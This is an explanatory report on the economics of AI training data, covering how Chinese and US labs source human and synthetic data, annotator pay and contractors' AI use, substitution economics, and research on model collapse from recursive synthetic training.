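DeepSeek seems to have found a cheaper way to get data, by having its own researchers label it when they would otherwise be idle, at almost no extra cost. People familiar with the company told 硅星人 that nine in ten of its researchers do data-related work, and that teams label data while they wait for their turn on the chips. Yet DeepSeek has also created a dedicated data-buying job. A data seller told the same publication that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rarely buys from outside and that MiniMax has only recently begun to set up a purchasing process. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more from outside this year. In China, then, in-house production and outside purchases have been growing together.

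An industry insider told 虎嗅 that ByteDance got excellent video data by having its best-paid staff work on it directly. Its language-model teams did not copy the method, because the company promoted people for papers and new model designs and gave little credit for cleaning data. In cases like this one, a lab buys data from outside suppliers because of how it rewards its own staff, and a change in management could bring the work back in-house.

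A purchasing manager gave 虎嗅 two further reasons for buying data. Large Chinese companies approve budgets for chips and data at the start of the year, and when they can't get enough advanced chips, they may as well spend the data budget. Buying from vendors also helps protect a lab from legal trouble over copyright or privacy. Neither reason has much to do with what models need, so if advanced chips became easier to buy, some of the spending on data could disappear even if training still required as much human input.

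Researchers told The Information that OpenAI manages its suppliers through a central data team, while at Anthropic, which has tried many start-ups, individual teams or researchers often make their own deals. A few such deals can quickly bring a start-up to $10 million in annualised revenue. Stephanie Palazzolo, who wrote the article, doubted that these start-ups had any lasting advantage. A vendor's revenue can depend on one enthusiastic researcher and end when that researcher changes projects.

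### Who does the work and what they earn

Data work used to mean sorting spam or marking stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars, Mahapatra told 硅星人. Any careful person could do it. Mercor now recruits mathematics olympiad medallists and people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard to write out solutions and scoring rubrics. Some rubrics have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than a hundred.

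PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising that rate to civil rights attorneys, and the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure. But Mercor's average payout is about $470 a week, so few people can earn this much for long.

*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) covers the other end of the market, with a survey of people who do small online tasks for platforms such as Microworkers and Appen. The workers earned $1.22 an hour on average, and about $59 a month. Three quarters needed this income to pay their bills. Some of their tasks had nothing to do with AI, such as following social media accounts to make them look popular. The lawyers' advertised rate is more than 300 times these workers' hourly pay, but the jobs and countries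 differ, and the comparison does not show whether pay for simple work has fallen.

There is more direct evidence of falling pay in the middle of the market. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that rates for data labelling had dropped across major AI firms, as they did for some workers on Meta's Musen project. Labs have added highly qualified experts, but general raters are still in demand. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026), published on November 30, 2026, includes an email inviting Horgan to join Mercor's "Generalist Expert" network, whose members write prompts and grade answers on general reasoning.

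Work at every level can end without warning. Katya, the Mercor copywriter, had been working for two days when her project paused. A few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker describes a project that was meant to last two months at 20 hours a week but ended after two weeks of about ten hours each, roughly an eighth of the expected hours.

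Companies and workers sometimes give conflicting accounts of their agreements. Foody maintains that Mercor warned the Musen workers, but one contractor said managers kept stressing that the client was happy and had extended the work to the end of the year, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Both accounts could be true, since managers who don't know a lab's plans can pass on optimistic news in good faith.

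bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid workforce as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them accept unstable work because they have few alternatives. In a stronger job market, vendors might have to pay more for the same expertise or offer steadier jobs. 虎嗅 reports that Handshake's AI business already employs about 800 experts full time.

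### Contractors who use AI

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which put the size of such projects at more than 10,000 people. Some contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users, and others review the raters' work. One person who had used AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three contractors had worked for Mercor, which replied that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

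Cox does not give a rate of AI use. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but even an exact count of dismissals would not give the rate, because reviewers may miss some AI users. A vendor that dismisses 200 of 10,000 people for using AI has a rate of 2% if its reviewers catch everyone who does so, and 10% if they catch one in five. The people who talk to reporters may also have worked on unusually troubled projects. The evidence shows that the practice exists and that vendors take it seriously, but it is too limited to estimate what share of human data it affects.

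The internal documents help explain why detection is expensive. OpenAI's projects ban automatic AI detectors as unreliable, and reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to check grammar. Reviewers look for repeated words, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work, and they may not tell a suspect which signs they noticed. Vendors also watch contractors directly. Katya had to agree to install monitoring software on her computer.

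How much checking adds to the cost depends on the work. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer earning $60 an hour who spends half an hour checking a $500 task adds $30, or 6%. A preference rating may take only a few minutes, and the simplest way to check it is to have another person make the same judgement, which doubles the cost.

AI use also harms the data differently than ordinary carelessness does. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random ratings mostly weaken the signal. If raters would prefer one answer 73% of the time and one rating in ten is random, the figure falls to about 71%, and the reward model still learns which answer is better. But contractors who consult the same chatbot will tend to share its preferences, which the lab could have collected itself for a few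 cents, and the chatbot's mistakes will not cancel out however many ratings the lab buys.

Some vendors sell synthetic data on purpose. 虎嗅 quotes Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher, as saying that small data start-ups sell almost only synthetic data, with at most a quick look from a person before delivery. Others use large numbers of accounts to collect long reasoning examples from leading models, clean them up a little and sell them as premium data. 虎嗅's sources expect that business to disappear because labs can produce such examples themselves. Cai also accuses vendors of commonly passing off tasks invented by contractors as records of real work. He has an interest in saying so, since he offers to tell the two apart.

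These practices mean that the vendors' revenue overstates how much labs spend on human work. They also make human data harder to sell. If a lab cannot tell AI-assisted data from data people made unaided, and its models learn equally well from both, it has little reason to pay an expert's rate. If the models learn less from AI-assisted data, the lab has to pay for more checking, which makes human data even more expensive. The rules on OpenAI's projects suggest that it expects its models to learn less from AI-assisted data. In September 2026 it was still paying thousands of people for their own judgement, and paying others to make sure the judgement was their own.

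## Economic theory: when cheaper synthetic data lowers or raises spending on people

A model can draft a task or rank two answers for far less than an expert charges, so labs may spend less on people as models improve. But cheaper synthetic data also makes training as a whole cheaper, so labs may train more and buy more of everything that training uses, including human work. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1930s, mostly to predict how cheaper machines affect the demand for workers.

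### The two-input formula

Suppose a lab produces training from two inputs, human-curated data and synthetic data. Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard formula for labour and capital. With synthetic data in the place of capital, it becomes:

% change in human data used = s × (σ − η) × % change in the price of synthetic data

- *s* is synthetic data's share of what the lab spends on the two inputs.
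- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input replaces the other. If synthetic data becomes 1% cheaper relative to human data, and the lab does the same amount of training, the ratio of synthetic to human data rises by σ%. At σ = 0 the lab needs the two in fixed proportions.
- η (eta) is how strongly demand for training responds to its cost. If η is 1.5, a 1% fall in cost leads labs to do 1.5% more training.

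If s = 0.5 and η = 1.5, a 10% fall in the price of synthetic data makes training 5% cheaper, because synthetic data is half the cost. Labs then do 7.5% more training. They also use more synthetic data and less human data in each unit of training, and σ determines the size of that shift.

| Effect on human data | σ = 0.5 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs do more training | +7.5% | +7.5% |
| Labs switch to synthetic data | −2.5% | −15% |
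| Net change | +5% | −7.5% |

When synthetic data gets cheaper, the quantity of human data bought rises if η is larger than σ and falls if σ is larger. The share s affects only the size of the change. The formula holds the price of human data fixed, so spending on people changes by the same percentage as the quantity.

At the leading labs, s is probably above 0.5. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 news article, mentions guesses that labs devote about 20% of their computing to generating data. Barber and Denain give a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and a fifth of that is $3.8 billion. If OpenAI spent $1 billion on human data, s would be about 0.8, and the two results in the table would become +8% and −12%.

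### Where the formula fits labs badly

The derivation assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the training produced, that labs take market prices as given, and that they charge customers exactly what an extra unit costs to produce. Labs that kept part of the saving as profit would cut prices less, so demand for training would grow less than the formula implies.

Hamermesh (1984) points out in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run* that buyers must also be able to get as much of either input as they want at the going price. Experts are sometimes too scarce for that. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments that train models to resist attacks, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire" (red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses). When experts are scarce, higher demand raises their pay more than their hours,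 so spending on people still rises, but less of the increase buys extra work.

The formula is also reliable only for small price changes, because s changes as prices do. Chirinko and Mallick (2011) found that the original derivation, by the economist John Hicks, and later ones had wrongly treated such shares as constant. The error grows with the size of the price change, and the cost of model output can change a great deal. Suppose synthetic data becomes ten times cheaper, with the same starting values as in the table and σ held constant. At σ = 0.5, the lab uses 2.3 times as much human data as before. Even if synthetic data were free, the lab would use only four times as much, because human data, whose price hasn't changed, would then be the whole cost. At σ = 3, the use of human data falls by about 95%.

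### How well synthetic data substitutes for human data

The answer therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for training data. In their research agenda, *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) accept that labs can partly substitute computing for data by generating synthetic data, but describe the elasticities as "empirically undetermined". Some theorists choose a value for convenience. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) models the data market with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in which σ is exactly 1, and assumes that human data becomes more valuable as synthetic data spreads. Its favourable results for human data depend heavily on these assumptions and are not evidence about σ.

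Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, come closer to measuring it. They spent equal budgets on human-rated and synthetic preference data, estimating that a human-rated example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent. They then trained three small open models, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, to give helpful answers and to summarise posts. Another model judged how often the trained models' outputs beat a reference answer.

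Most of the benefit from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, and further spending brought no improvement. The same money bought so few human examples (769 for $1,000) that models trained on them for helpfulness barely improved. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarisation. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources did not help. In one case, the mixtures won 52 to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic run.

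These results suggest that σ depends on how good the lab wants its model to be. Up to a certain level of quality, a few dollars of synthetic data replaced hundreds of dollars of human ratings, so the two were close substitutes. Beyond that level, more synthetic data didn't help, and on helpfulness only human data improved two of the models further. Leading labs mostly buy data to extend what their models can do, so σ may be much lower for them than for a lab that is catching up.

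The experiment's synthetic answers came from a single small model, and a better one would probably have raised the level at which those answers stopped helping. But the human data were ordinary preference ratings, and a model may not replace an expert's $500 task as easily. The judge agreed with two human raters 66 to 78% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, though this check covered only 50 comparisons per task.

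Research on ordinary workplaces also suggests that experts are harder to replace. Hamermesh's survey found that wages affect demand more for workers with less general education and training, and that skilled labour and machinery tend to be complements. The studies it covers are of factories and offices before 1984, but the pattern fits data work, which has been shifting from simple labelling to expert tasks.

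### When models draft and experts check

A lab may use both inputs on the same task, with a model writing a draft and an expert correcting it. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI drafts cut the expert cost per accepted task from $500 to $200. A lab that used to pay experts $50 million for 100,000 tasks would now pay $20 million for the same number. To keep its spending on experts level, it would have to buy 250,000 tasks, or 2.5 times as many.

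The number of tasks a lab wants depends on more than the cost of experts, because the lab also pays for the model's attempts at each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), writing for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, estimated the cost of these attempts in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected a typical attempt to take 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, an attempt would cost $7.50. A lab that made 64 attempts at a task per training run would spend $480, and one that reused the task in five runs would spend $2,400 in total.

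Including that computing, AI drafts cut the cost of using a task from $2,900 to $2,600, or about 10%. If η is 1.5, the lab uses about 18% more tasks, and its spending on experts falls from $50 million to about $24 million. For that spending to stay at $50 million, η would have to be above 8, which is implausible, and the lab would have to spend $600 million on computing instead of $240 million.

But computing budgets are growing for other reasons. The projected $19 billion for OpenAI is roughly double the 2025 figure, and a budget that doubles every year reaches 2.5 times its starting size in about 16 months. If labs spent that growth on more tasks, experts could soon earn as much as before. However, Erdil and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI finding that attempts were getting about five times longer each year. Unless tokens become much cheaper, longer attempts would use up the whole increase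 and the number of tasks would fall.

### Why spending on people might last

Labs could respond by spending more on each task instead of buying more tasks. Erdil and colleagues expected this because poor tasks waste most of the computing in an expensive training run.

Another invented example illustrates the argument. Suppose half of all $200 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks, and the computing spent on a faulty task is wasted. If computing costs $2,400 per task, the lab spends $5,200 per sound task when it buys $200 tasks and about $3,800 when it buys $1,000 tasks. Erdil and colleagues reported in August 2025 that a typical attempt used 100,000 tokens. At that length, computing costs only $480 per task, and a sound task costs $1,360 with the $200 tasks and about $1,640 with the $1,000 tasks. The two kinds cost the same per sound task when computing costs $800 per task.

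The real cost of computing may be near that point. The $15 price is what customers paid xAI, so it includes any profit margin. If the computing cost a third as much, the $2,400 would fall to $800. Erdil and colleagues defend the higher figure because a lab could have sold the same computing to customers, but this is right only if customers would have bought it. They also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Mechanize sells carefully made tasks and the article ends with a job advertisement. They expected labs to pay a few thousand dollars per task by about now, but in early 2026 most prices were still between $200 and $2,000.

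Even if higher-quality tasks are worth the extra money, labs need not spend it on people. At $15 per million tokens, the extra $800 for the expensive task would buy about 53 million tokens, which a model could use to draft, test and repair the cheap one. The argument for quality supports spending on experts only as long as they improve tasks more per dollar than models do.

Labs are most likely to keep paying people for work that is hard to check. Cai quotes a rule from the AI researcher Jason Wei that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. If so, labs will first finish the work that a test or proof checker can score. That will leave work such as negotiating a contract or advising a patient, where the best available verifier is often someone who does it for a living. The work that labs need from people would then become harder and more expensive per hour,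 even as models took over most of what people do now.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to think a lot of such work remains. Programmers left a written record of almost everything they did, but for most jobs the internet holds only descriptions and advice. GitHub stores code and its history, for example, but Reed notes that nothing similar exists for closing a Series B, a start-up's second large round of investment. Reed guesses that without the internet, bringing models to their present level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work, and thinks most other fields are in that position.

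Buying that much data would be far too expensive, since ten billion hours at $50 an hour is $500 billion for a single field. A field can therefore need a huge amount of human data without a lab ever paying for it. The lab would look instead for data that people produce in their ordinary work.

### Why it might fade

The two-input formula leaves out a difference between labour and data. An employer pays for every hour of labour, but a lab that owns a dataset can reuse it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data nonrival, meaning that one use does not reduce the supply for the next. A dataset can still lose value as it ages or leaks into other training material, but a lab does not have to buy its whole collection again for every model.

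Purchases therefore depend on how fast the lab wants its collection to grow. Suppose a lab starts the year with 100,000 useful tasks and loses half of them to ageing. To end the year with 200,000, it has to buy 150,000. To end with 100,000, it has to buy only 50,000, which is two thirds fewer, even though it relies on human data as much as it did at the start of the year. So a boom in purchases can reflect labs building up a stock, and can end once they have most of what they want.

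Skills add to this effect because once a model has learned one, the lab can save its successful attempts and train later models on them. The lab then rarely needs to pay experts to teach the same skill again, so the new data it buys has to teach something else.

Better verifiers would also reduce the need for people, though perhaps not to zero. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how much of a task is worth automating when each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. It finds that automating only part of the task is often cheapest. Using data on 420 visual tasks, it estimates that firms acting alone could profitably automate work accounting for only about 11% of the pay for those tasks.

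That could be good for data vendors, since a model that agrees with human graders 89% of the time could leave the disputed cases to experts for years. However, the same study found that many more tasks become worth automating when many users share the cost of one system. A lab that builds a good verifier can similarly spread its cost over millions of judgements. In the study's model, when users adopted shared systems, people usually kept only a small part of the task. The study concerns computer vision, so the comparison with training data is loose, but it suggests that experts could remain necessary and still earn much less in total.

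### A ceiling on what people can teach

The arguments so far assume that people know things that models do not. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens when that is no longer true. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster, without much extra hardware. A common objection is that such systems would run out of data.

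Forethought defines a "human-quality ceiling" as the best data a lab could easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration is below it. Labs have been moving towards the ceiling, and OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models. Up to the ceiling, a lab can improve its data by finding better experts. Above it, models would have to produce better examples than any person could, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer. Forethought expects reaching the ceiling to slow progress but not stop it.

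The ceiling is lower for demonstrations than for checking. A person who can't write a faster program can still time the program a model writes. Forethought acknowledges this in a footnote and adds that experts already build environments for tasks they could not solve themselves. So labs would stop paying for demonstrations well before they stopped paying for tasks and judgements, and would reach the ceiling at different times in different fields. Forethought also notes that data in many areas has been close to the ceiling for some time without an obvious slowdown. If that is right, labs can do without better human demonstrations fairly easily, which is bad for the people who sell them.

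Forethought's other main claim is that AI researchers could invent a learning method that needs far less data. Today's models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, so human learning shows that such a method is possible. Forethought also argues that learning methods carry over between fields much better than trained models do. A model trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero method worked for both games. A method that AI researchers developed on digital tasks might therefore work for most jobs.

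The evidence so far gives less support to this claim. The Dwarkesh Podcast trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of the progress that people usually credit to algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* reports little clear progress in how much models learn from each example.

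These findings are evidence against a steady improvement in sample efficiency, but they do not rule out a breakthrough. They also provide little evidence about paid human work. The experiment measured savings in computing, and the data improved mainly because developers collected more web pages and filtered them better.

Reed objects that even a method that learns a thousand times more from each example is useless where there are no examples. Reed also doubts that AI researchers could tell good general learning methods from bad ones without varied real problems to test them on. Forethought replies that researchers could test them on very different digital tasks and a few real ones. Forethought's argument is stronger for AI research itself, because labs do that work every day and can record all of it. For most other work, both sides agree that models need records of people doing it but disagree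 about how many.

Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their work for four months, giving a model about 300 years of experience in each. Li and colleagues count 1,016 occupations in the US government's database, so this would take about a million people. If a lab paid each of them a hypothetical $500 a month, the total would be about $2 billion, or one year of Mercor's revenue at its June 2026 rate. This would be a one-time expense. Reed thinks the first round of recordings would fail and labs would need several more, but even five rounds would cost about $10 billion in total.

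The two forecasts differ more about timing than about where the money ends up. If Forethought is right, labs will still need experts for some time, because automating AI research may require data on many parts of that work, and people can keep contributing until AI research is well beyond human level. Spending on experts would then drop quickly. If Reed is right, labs will need human data for much longer but will get it mainly by deploying models in real companies. Those companies and their staff would supply most of the data, and vendors might receive little of the money.

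### What people could still supply

Labs want some things from people that do not depend on people being cleverer than models, most obviously their preferences. A model may write better than any person and still fail to predict which of two kitchen designs a family would choose. Reed also argues that many preferences do not exist as data until people act on them in a market, so nobody can simulate them in advance.

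That makes people necessary, but they may not be expensive. However capable the model is, asking about 1,070 randomly chosen people is enough to estimate how a population divides between two options to within three percentage points. Labs would need to ask about many choices and ask again as tastes change, but each question would stay cheap. Users also reveal their preferences for free whenever they accept or reject a model's work.

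Private knowledge could cost much more. Companies hold records of how they price, design and negotiate, and many would not want their competitors to use a model trained on those records. Forethought thinks labs could pay more than the records are worth to their owners, or train a separate model for each company. But it also gives an example in which no sale happens. Three companies in the sandwich trade earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their secrets to an AI company, the industry would earn $9 a year. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third company could demand $4 of that because its secret would be the scarce one. The two sellers would share $1, less than the $2 they earn now, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. A sale by all three is unstable because at least one would get $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out.

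Where such sales do happen, the money may not reach the people who did the work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the original creators. The rest paid publishers, platforms and other intermediaries.

Accountability is the hardest of the three to price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say data platforms charge for coordination, quality assurance and liability as well as annotators' work. A lab that wants to sell a medical model may value a named doctor's approval of its test answers even if the doctor catches nothing, because the doctor takes some of the blame if the answers turn out to be wrong. But approving a sample takes far fewer hours than writing every task, and a lab could hire the doctor directly.

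## Model collapse: the mathematics and the experiments

Labs can save money by replacing human-curated data with model output only if models keep learning well from it. Research on *model collapse* gives a reason to doubt that they will. Every model makes mistakes, and a model trained on its output learns some of them, so the mistakes may add up over several generations. The basic effect appears in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

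### A worked case

Suppose a researcher estimates the average height in a population by measuring n people and taking the mean. Heights follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ. The usual measure of the estimate's accuracy is its error variance, the average squared error over many repetitions, which here equals σ²/n. With σ = 1 and n = 100, the error variance is 0.01 and the typical error is 0.1.

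Now the researcher throws the measurements away, generates 100 simulated heights from a bell curve centred on the estimate, and takes their mean as the new estimate. Each round adds an independent random error with the same variance, and nothing pulls the estimate back towards the truth, so after T rounds the error variance is Tσ²/n. After 20 rounds it is 0.20, which means a typical error of about 0.45. This regime is called *replacement*.

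Under *accumulation* the researcher keeps the data from every round. By round t the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data, so only 1/t of its error carries into the overall mean, which adds σ²/(n × t²) to the error variance. The total variance is σ²/n times the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.65. After 20 rounds the error variance is 0.016, and it barely grows after that.

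| Data behind the estimate in round 20 | Error variance |
|---|---|
| The first 100 real measurements alone | 0.010 |
| Replacement: 100 values generated from the last estimate | 0.200 |
| Replacement with a sample that grows by 100 each round: 2,000 generated values | 0.036 |
| Accumulation: 100 real measurements and 1,900 generated values | 0.016 |
| 2,000 real measurements | 0.0005 |

Accumulation keeps the error from growing much, but the 1,900 generated values still make the estimate 60% worse than one based on the first 100 measurements alone. The generated values come from the researcher's estimate, so they add no information about real people. Replacing them with real measurements would make the estimate about 32 times better.

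Model collapse affects rare cases more than averages. If one document in a collection of 10,000 describes a rare disease, a model that reproduced the collection's proportions perfectly and wrote 10,000 new documents would have a 37% chance of never mentioning the disease. If it never did, and the new documents replaced the originals as training data, no later model would be trained on any mention of the disease.

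### The experiment in *Nature*

The concern became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which models lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and has much less variety. Its mathematics assumes strict replacement, with every model learning only from the one before. A misprint obscured this assumption until *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.

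Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model scored 115 before training on the articles and 34 afterwards. They then cut the articles into passages of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens that followed each passage. They trained the next model on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran the whole sequence five times.

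When none of the original data was kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. If that is measured from 34, the models ended at 54 to 62, far better than 115, so training on synthetic text alone still taught them part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. The deterioration was more obvious in the text itself. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a confused paragraph about architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

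The models generated text by beam search, which probably made this worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random in proportion to their probability. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that such methods over-represent common text even when the model itself is perfect. Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repeated phrases were to blame by penalising repetition, but the penalty doubled the perplexity.

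They concluded that developers would need lasting access to human-produced data, and that "data about human interactions with LLMs will be increasingly valuable". They also expected that whoever had collected web text before the web began to fill with model output would have an advantage.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that old data disappears. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the sets so far, including the original.

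The loss is measured on held-out stories and is the logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6 and a loss of 2.91 to about 18.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, with less random word choice | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
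| Llama 2 design, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

Every model got worse under replacement, and none did under accumulation. The second row supports the suspicion about beam search. When the models favoured their most likely words, they got worse far faster under replacement but still did not get worse under accumulation. In another test, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but let the synthetic set grow as large as the accumulated one. The loss in the fourth generation was 2.18, lower than under ordinary replacement but higher than at the start.

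Accumulation did slight harm in the worked case but helped here, probably because later models had more text and so trained for more steps. A smaller test with a fifth of the stories supports this explanation. The first model scored 2.56 after one pass through the stories. Adding three synthetic sets lowered the score to 2.28 by the fourth generation, but making three passes through the original stories lowered it to 1.99, about twice the improvement. With three passes, the further gain from accumulation shrank to 0.12. The synthetic stories did no damage, but much of their benefit seems to have come from extra training.

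GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment is synthetic. The test supports keeping a fixed, good-quality reference set but provides no evidence that people have to write it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found similar patterns in models that generate molecule shapes and faces. With replacement, the face model eventually drew nearly the same face every time. Accumulation made the decline much slower, and the model still drew both men and women, but glasses and accessories became scarce. Rare features can therefore disappear while the average score holds up fairly well.

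For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an output, they proved that the error follows the same sums as in the worked case. Replacement multiplies the first model's error by the number of generations, and accumulation multiplies it by at most π²/6. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to many other statistical models. It also simulates a lab that keeps all its data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size, as a lab with a fixed computing budget might. The error seemed to level off at a higher value, though it may have been rising slowly.

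A lab could also limit the drift by generating more data each round. If round t of the worked case used 100 × t² generated values, the error variance would follow the same sum as accumulation and stay below 0.0165, but round 20 alone would need 40,000 values. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses how fast the sample must grow and finds that it must grow even faster when the training method is biased. Generated data might be cheap enough for a lab to afford this, but the estimate would never become better than the one from the first 100 measurements.

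### How a small share can stop progress

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) mixes real and synthetic data once, instead of following a chain of models, and studies whether a larger mixture in the same proportions makes a better model.

Suppose someone averages thousands of weights, and 1% of the readings come from a scale that reads one kilogram too heavy. The average will be 10 grams too high, however many readings there are. For linear regression, Dohmatob and colleagues derived a formula with the same structure:

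error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

- *n* is the total number of examples, and *d* is the number of inputs.
- *σ²* is the random noise in the answers.
- *p* is the share of examples that are synthetic.
- *c²* is how far the synthetic answers are from the truth, as an average squared difference.

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If p stays fixed and the synthetic answers stay flawed, the error cannot fall below p² × c². Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that a synthetic share as small as 1% can eventually stop larger training sets from helping.

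Suppose there are 100 inputs, the noise is 1, and c² is also 1, so the synthetic answers are about as far off as ordinary noise. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, and the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples. With 1%, the floor is 0.0001, and they are equal only at a million. Because the floor falls with the square of the synthetic share, a small share matters only to a lab that already has a great deal of data, as frontier labs do.

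The experiments partly match the theory. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, gains from extra data slowed and then stopped as the synthetic share rose. In a language model with 124 million weights, trained on simple stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the gains. Dohmatob and colleagues expected those gains to stop with more data, but did not report observing this. They also trained deeper models on synthetic stories alone. These models did better than a shallower one when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens and worse on more than about 30 billion, which suggests that a bigger model does not solve the problem and may learn the flaws more thoroughly.

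Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not help much either. In their analysis, the best weight for flawed synthetic data falls towards zero as the dataset grows, so a lab that can recognise such data should leave it out. Otherwise, it cannot get below the floor unless it makes the synthetic data more accurate. Checking answers before training on them does this by lowering c², but the experiments described so far did not include that step.

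### Why the two results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between "accumulation avoids collapse" and "1% synthetic data causes collapse" comes from different meanings of "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, sometimes more than one in the same paper. Some require the error to grow without limit, while others require only some increase in error over real data, a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, or a weaker benefit from extra data.

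They describe a disagreement over a single graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it was evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

In the worked case, too, whether accumulation avoids collapse depends on the definition. It avoids collapse if the term means error that grows without limit, since the error variance never passes 0.0165. If collapse means doing worse than with the original data alone, accumulation causes it, because the error variance is 0.016 instead of 0.010. Accumulation also fails Dohmatob and colleagues' test, since 1,900 extra examples brought no improvement.

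The results differ in their assumptions as well as their definitions. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that synthetic answers stay wrong by a fixed amount, while under accumulation the error depends on how much real data the first model had. If the researcher in the worked case had begun with a million measurements instead of 100, the error variance would never exceed about 0.0000016, too small to notice. A lab with an enormous human corpus and a good first model is closer to this case, but only if its models' errors come mainly from having too few examples. If the errors have another cause, such as a systematic tendency to write blandly, more human text at the start may not remove them, and Dohmatob and colleagues' more pessimistic formula fits better.

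The number of generations also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the simplest model of collapse, in which every output eventually becomes identical. The expected number of generations before this happens is proportional to the size of the dataset times a measure of its variety. For a dataset on the scale of all public text, about a quadrillion tokens, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse. But that estimate is for nearly total loss, and a single document can disappear much sooner, as with the document about the rare disease, which had a 37% chance of vanishing in one generation.

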